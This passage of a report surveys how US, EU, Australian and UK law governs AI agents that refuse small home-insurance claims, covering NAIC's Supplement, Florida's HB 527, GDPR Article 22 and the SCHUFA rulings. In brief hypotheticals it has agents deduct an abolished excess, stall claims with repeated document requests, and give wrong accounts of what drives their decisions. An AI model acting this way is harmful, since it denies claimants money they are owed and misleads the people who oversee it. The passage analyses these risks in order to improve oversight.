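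Version 7.0 also directs examiners to ask for documents that support a company's description of its controls. Several commenters wanted a formal standard of evidence, but the working group left that to its existing examination handbooks. New questions cover whether the people who validate a system are independent of its developers, which changes require a new approval, and how an insurer learns that a vendor has changed its model.

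Other changes favour the industry. Regulators may now leave rule-based systems and fixed formulas out of the inquiry. According to Legal 500, this is because rate filings already provide enough oversight of them. That reasoning fits pricing models but not claims software. A rate filing sets out how an insurer calculates premiums, so it wouldn't reveal that the payout code deducts an excess the insurer has abolished. Examiners should therefore hesitate to apply this exclusion to claims software.

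The working group also removed a standard question about testing for "proxy relationships", the kind of indirect link to race at issue in *Huskey v. State Farm*. Examiners can still investigate such links under existing discrimination law.

It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted version 7.0 at its November meeting. The meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as planned, and there seems to be no public report of a vote. Either way, the questions are optional, and examiners already have the power to ask them.

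California's insurance department has opened a survey on the responsible use of AI and announced a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

### Bills that would reserve refusals for people

Florida's House Bill 527, introduced for the 2026 legislative session, would go further than the Supplement. It would require a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim. That person would have to analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI output. The denial would have to identify the person and state that an AI system was not the sole basis for the decision. A similar Florida bill failed in 2025.

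The 2026 bill doesn't appear to have become law either. The later Mondaq review lists Colorado as the only state that has imposed new AI requirements on insurers through legislation. The review evidently doesn't count health insurance laws, because California has required since January 2025 that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional decide any denial based on medical necessity. The review is therefore good but not conclusive evidence about Florida.

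Colorado's law forbids insurers to use algorithms or outside consumer data in ways that discriminate unfairly. It covers claims management as well as pricing, but it doesn't require a person to make any decision. No US state seems to require that a person, rather than software, make the decision to refuse a food claim.

Such a requirement would cost little. In the earlier example of 10,000 food claims, the agents proposed to refuse 500. If a person decided each of these, at 20 minutes and 20 dollars per decision, the work would take about 167 hours and cost 10,000 dollars, or one dollar per claim received.

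The Florida bill's requirement for independent analysis is its most useful part, since a reviewer who only reads the agents' summary will repeat their mistakes. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because a reviewer's name on a letter doesn't show that they opened the file. The bill wouldn't help customers who abandon a claim after the third request for documents, because the insurer never denies those claims.

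### European Union

The insurance entry in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers only systems for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Trade articles often apply the "high-risk" label to insurance AI much more broadly. An agent that handles food claims falls outside the entry on two counts, because it deals with home insurance and it decides claims rather than assessing risk or setting prices.

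The classification matters to claimants because the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions only where the system is on the high-risk list. A customer whose food claim fails therefore can't use that right. A system that talks to customers must still make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. If an insurer analysed a caller's voice for emotions, the system would probably fall under a separate high-risk entry on emotion recognition.

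In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, issued an opinion on insurance AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. This includes AI used for property claims. The opinion creates no new legal requirements but explains how existing insurance law applies to fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and security. Under the opinion, insurers should match their controls to the risk. This presumably means fewer controls for food claims than for life insurance pricing, although a fault that can reach thousands of customers in one night is a reason not to reduce them too far.

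Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026) describes an April 2026 letter in which EIOPA warned that the AI Act could overlap with insurance law. EIOPA added that supervision could become inconsistent if member states put authorities other than the insurance supervisors in charge.

Data protection law is more important than the AI Act when a claim is refused automatically. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal denies the customer money she claims under a contract, so it probably has a legal effect even when the sum is small.

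Under the article's three exceptions, an insurer may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It would struggle to argue that automated refusals are necessary when people could decide 500 of them in 167 hours. This is easier to argue for automated payments, and few customers would object to them.

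German law also explicitly distinguishes between paying and refusing a claim. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act permits automated decisions on insurance claims when the insurer grants what the customer asked for. Its other exception covers fixed fee scales for medical treatment, and neither exception covers refusing a food claim. The rule closely matches systems that pay claims on their own and send every refusal to a person. A German insurer that wanted to automate refusals would have to rely on the GDPR's contract or consent exceptions.

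An insurer can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The US examiners' first two considerations, written years later, are almost identical to these requirements.

The EU's Court of Justice broadened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision and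 the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The same reasoning could apply to fraud scores. If an insurer's staff refuse nearly every claim that a vendor's program scores above 90, the vendor may be making automated decisions about the claimants and have its own duties to explain them. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends, because the court didn't say how heavily someone must rely on a score. The case also concerned two separate companies, whereas an insurer may run its agents itself.

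A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For a refused food claim, this could mean telling the customer that the insurer would have paid if the records had shown a four-hour power cut instead of a three-hour one. The insurer would first have to test that statement on its own system, because language models' accounts of what would change their decisions are often wrong.

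### Australia

Claims handling has required a financial services licence in Australia since January 2022. A licensed insurer must handle claims "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can take it to court if it doesn't. The Insurance Contracts Act also requires insurer and customer to treat each other with the utmost good faith. Neither law makes an exception for software or requires a person to decide a refusal.

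The industry code's deadlines specify what promptness means. Besides the limits of ten business days and four months described earlier, the code requires an update at least every 20 business days. If a customer shows that she urgently needs the money, the insurer should speed up its assessment or pay an advance within five business days. An agent that treats all food claims alike would fail to meet this duty, which is one reason to ask about hardship on the claim form.

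An automated system could also delay a decision without missing the ten-business-day deadline. That period begins only when the insurer has all the information it needs, so an agent could postpone the start by repeatedly asking for more receipts. The four-month limit restricts this because it runs from the claim, but a claimant could still wait up to four months for 150 dollars.

If Laura complains and the insurer stands by its refusal, she can take the dispute to the ombudsman, AFCA, free of charge. The insurer would have to justify the refusal with records and policy terms, not by saying that its system produced the result. AFCA's decision binds the insurer if Laura accepts it.

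The Privacy Act's new duties for automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026. They apply when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information the program uses and list separately the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it contributes to.

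A system like Nemo seems to fall within this wording even if a person approves every payment, because the agents check the cover and calculate the amount. The Act's examples of decisions that may qualify include those about rights under a contract. An insurer could still argue that the outcome of a 250-dollar claim isn't significant enough.

Laura wouldn't gain much from the disclosure, because a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, not individual ones. The new duties don't entitle her to be told that an agent handled her claim, to have the result explained or to have a person review it. They would, however, make it harder for Allianz Australia to leave open whether people approve all food payments, since the law distinguishes between the two arrangements.

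ASIC has reason to examine more than privacy policies. Its 2024 review of AI at 23 licensed financial companies, *Beware the gap*, found that nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about AI.

### United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. The regulator's Consumer Duty also requires insurers to aim for good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. Every insurance contract includes an implied term that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time. A customer can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the insurer rejects her complaint or takes more than eight weeks to respond to it.

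Britain now restricts automated decisions less than the EU does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction in Article 22 with a more permissive rule and keeps strict limits mainly for sensitive information such as health data. An insurer may automate a refusal if it tells the customer about the decision and lets her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply unless a person had *meaningful* involvement in the decision. A customer making a food claim would therefore usually reach a person only after the refusal, and only if she asked.

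### The dispute over AI-specific rules

US insurers' trade groups argue that existing law is mostly enough and that new questions create work without protecting anyone. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported heavy criticism of the pilot before it began. By version 7.0, insurers were objecting more specifically that the definition of "Adverse Consumer Impact" could include lawful acts, such as raising a premium, and that some questions could cover ordinary office tools. The working group rejected both complaints, according to Legal 500.

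The first complaint is partly valid for insurance claims too, because a correct refusal is lawful even though it hurts the customer. But an examiner has to review all refusals to find the unlawful ones, so narrowing the definition in advance would defeat the purpose of asking.

Consumer advocates think the regulators have asked for too little. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) quotes their description of the NAIC's work on AI as "devoid of any guidance" and reports criticism that the association is too close to the industry. When the NAIC was drafting the Model Bulletin, the Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group, argued that regulators should require tests of how insurers' systems actually treat consumers. The bulletin mostly concerns how companies govern those systems.

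The federal government is also involved in the dispute. In late 2025, the White House issued an executive order that sought to discourage state AI laws it called "onerous". The NAIC opposes any federal law that would override the states' oversight of insurers' AI, and says consumers would lose protection.

The industry is right that an automated refusal like Laura's needs few new rules. She receives a letter with reasons, can see that they are wrong, and can complain under existing law. But existing law depends heavily on the customer noticing the error. If an agent deducts the wrong excess, or sends one neighbourhood's claims to a slower queue, nobody receives a letter explaining it. The advocates' case for testing outcomes is strongest for these errors, which a rule requiring a person to sign every refusal would not catch.

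The Supplement could help examiners find such errors, but the public may never learn the results. Regulators will keep insurers' answers confidential, and Silverstein advises companies to protect them as trade secrets. A state could keep those answers confidential and still publish how many small property claims its insurers refused, how many of those refusals they later reversed, and how many claims customers abandoned.
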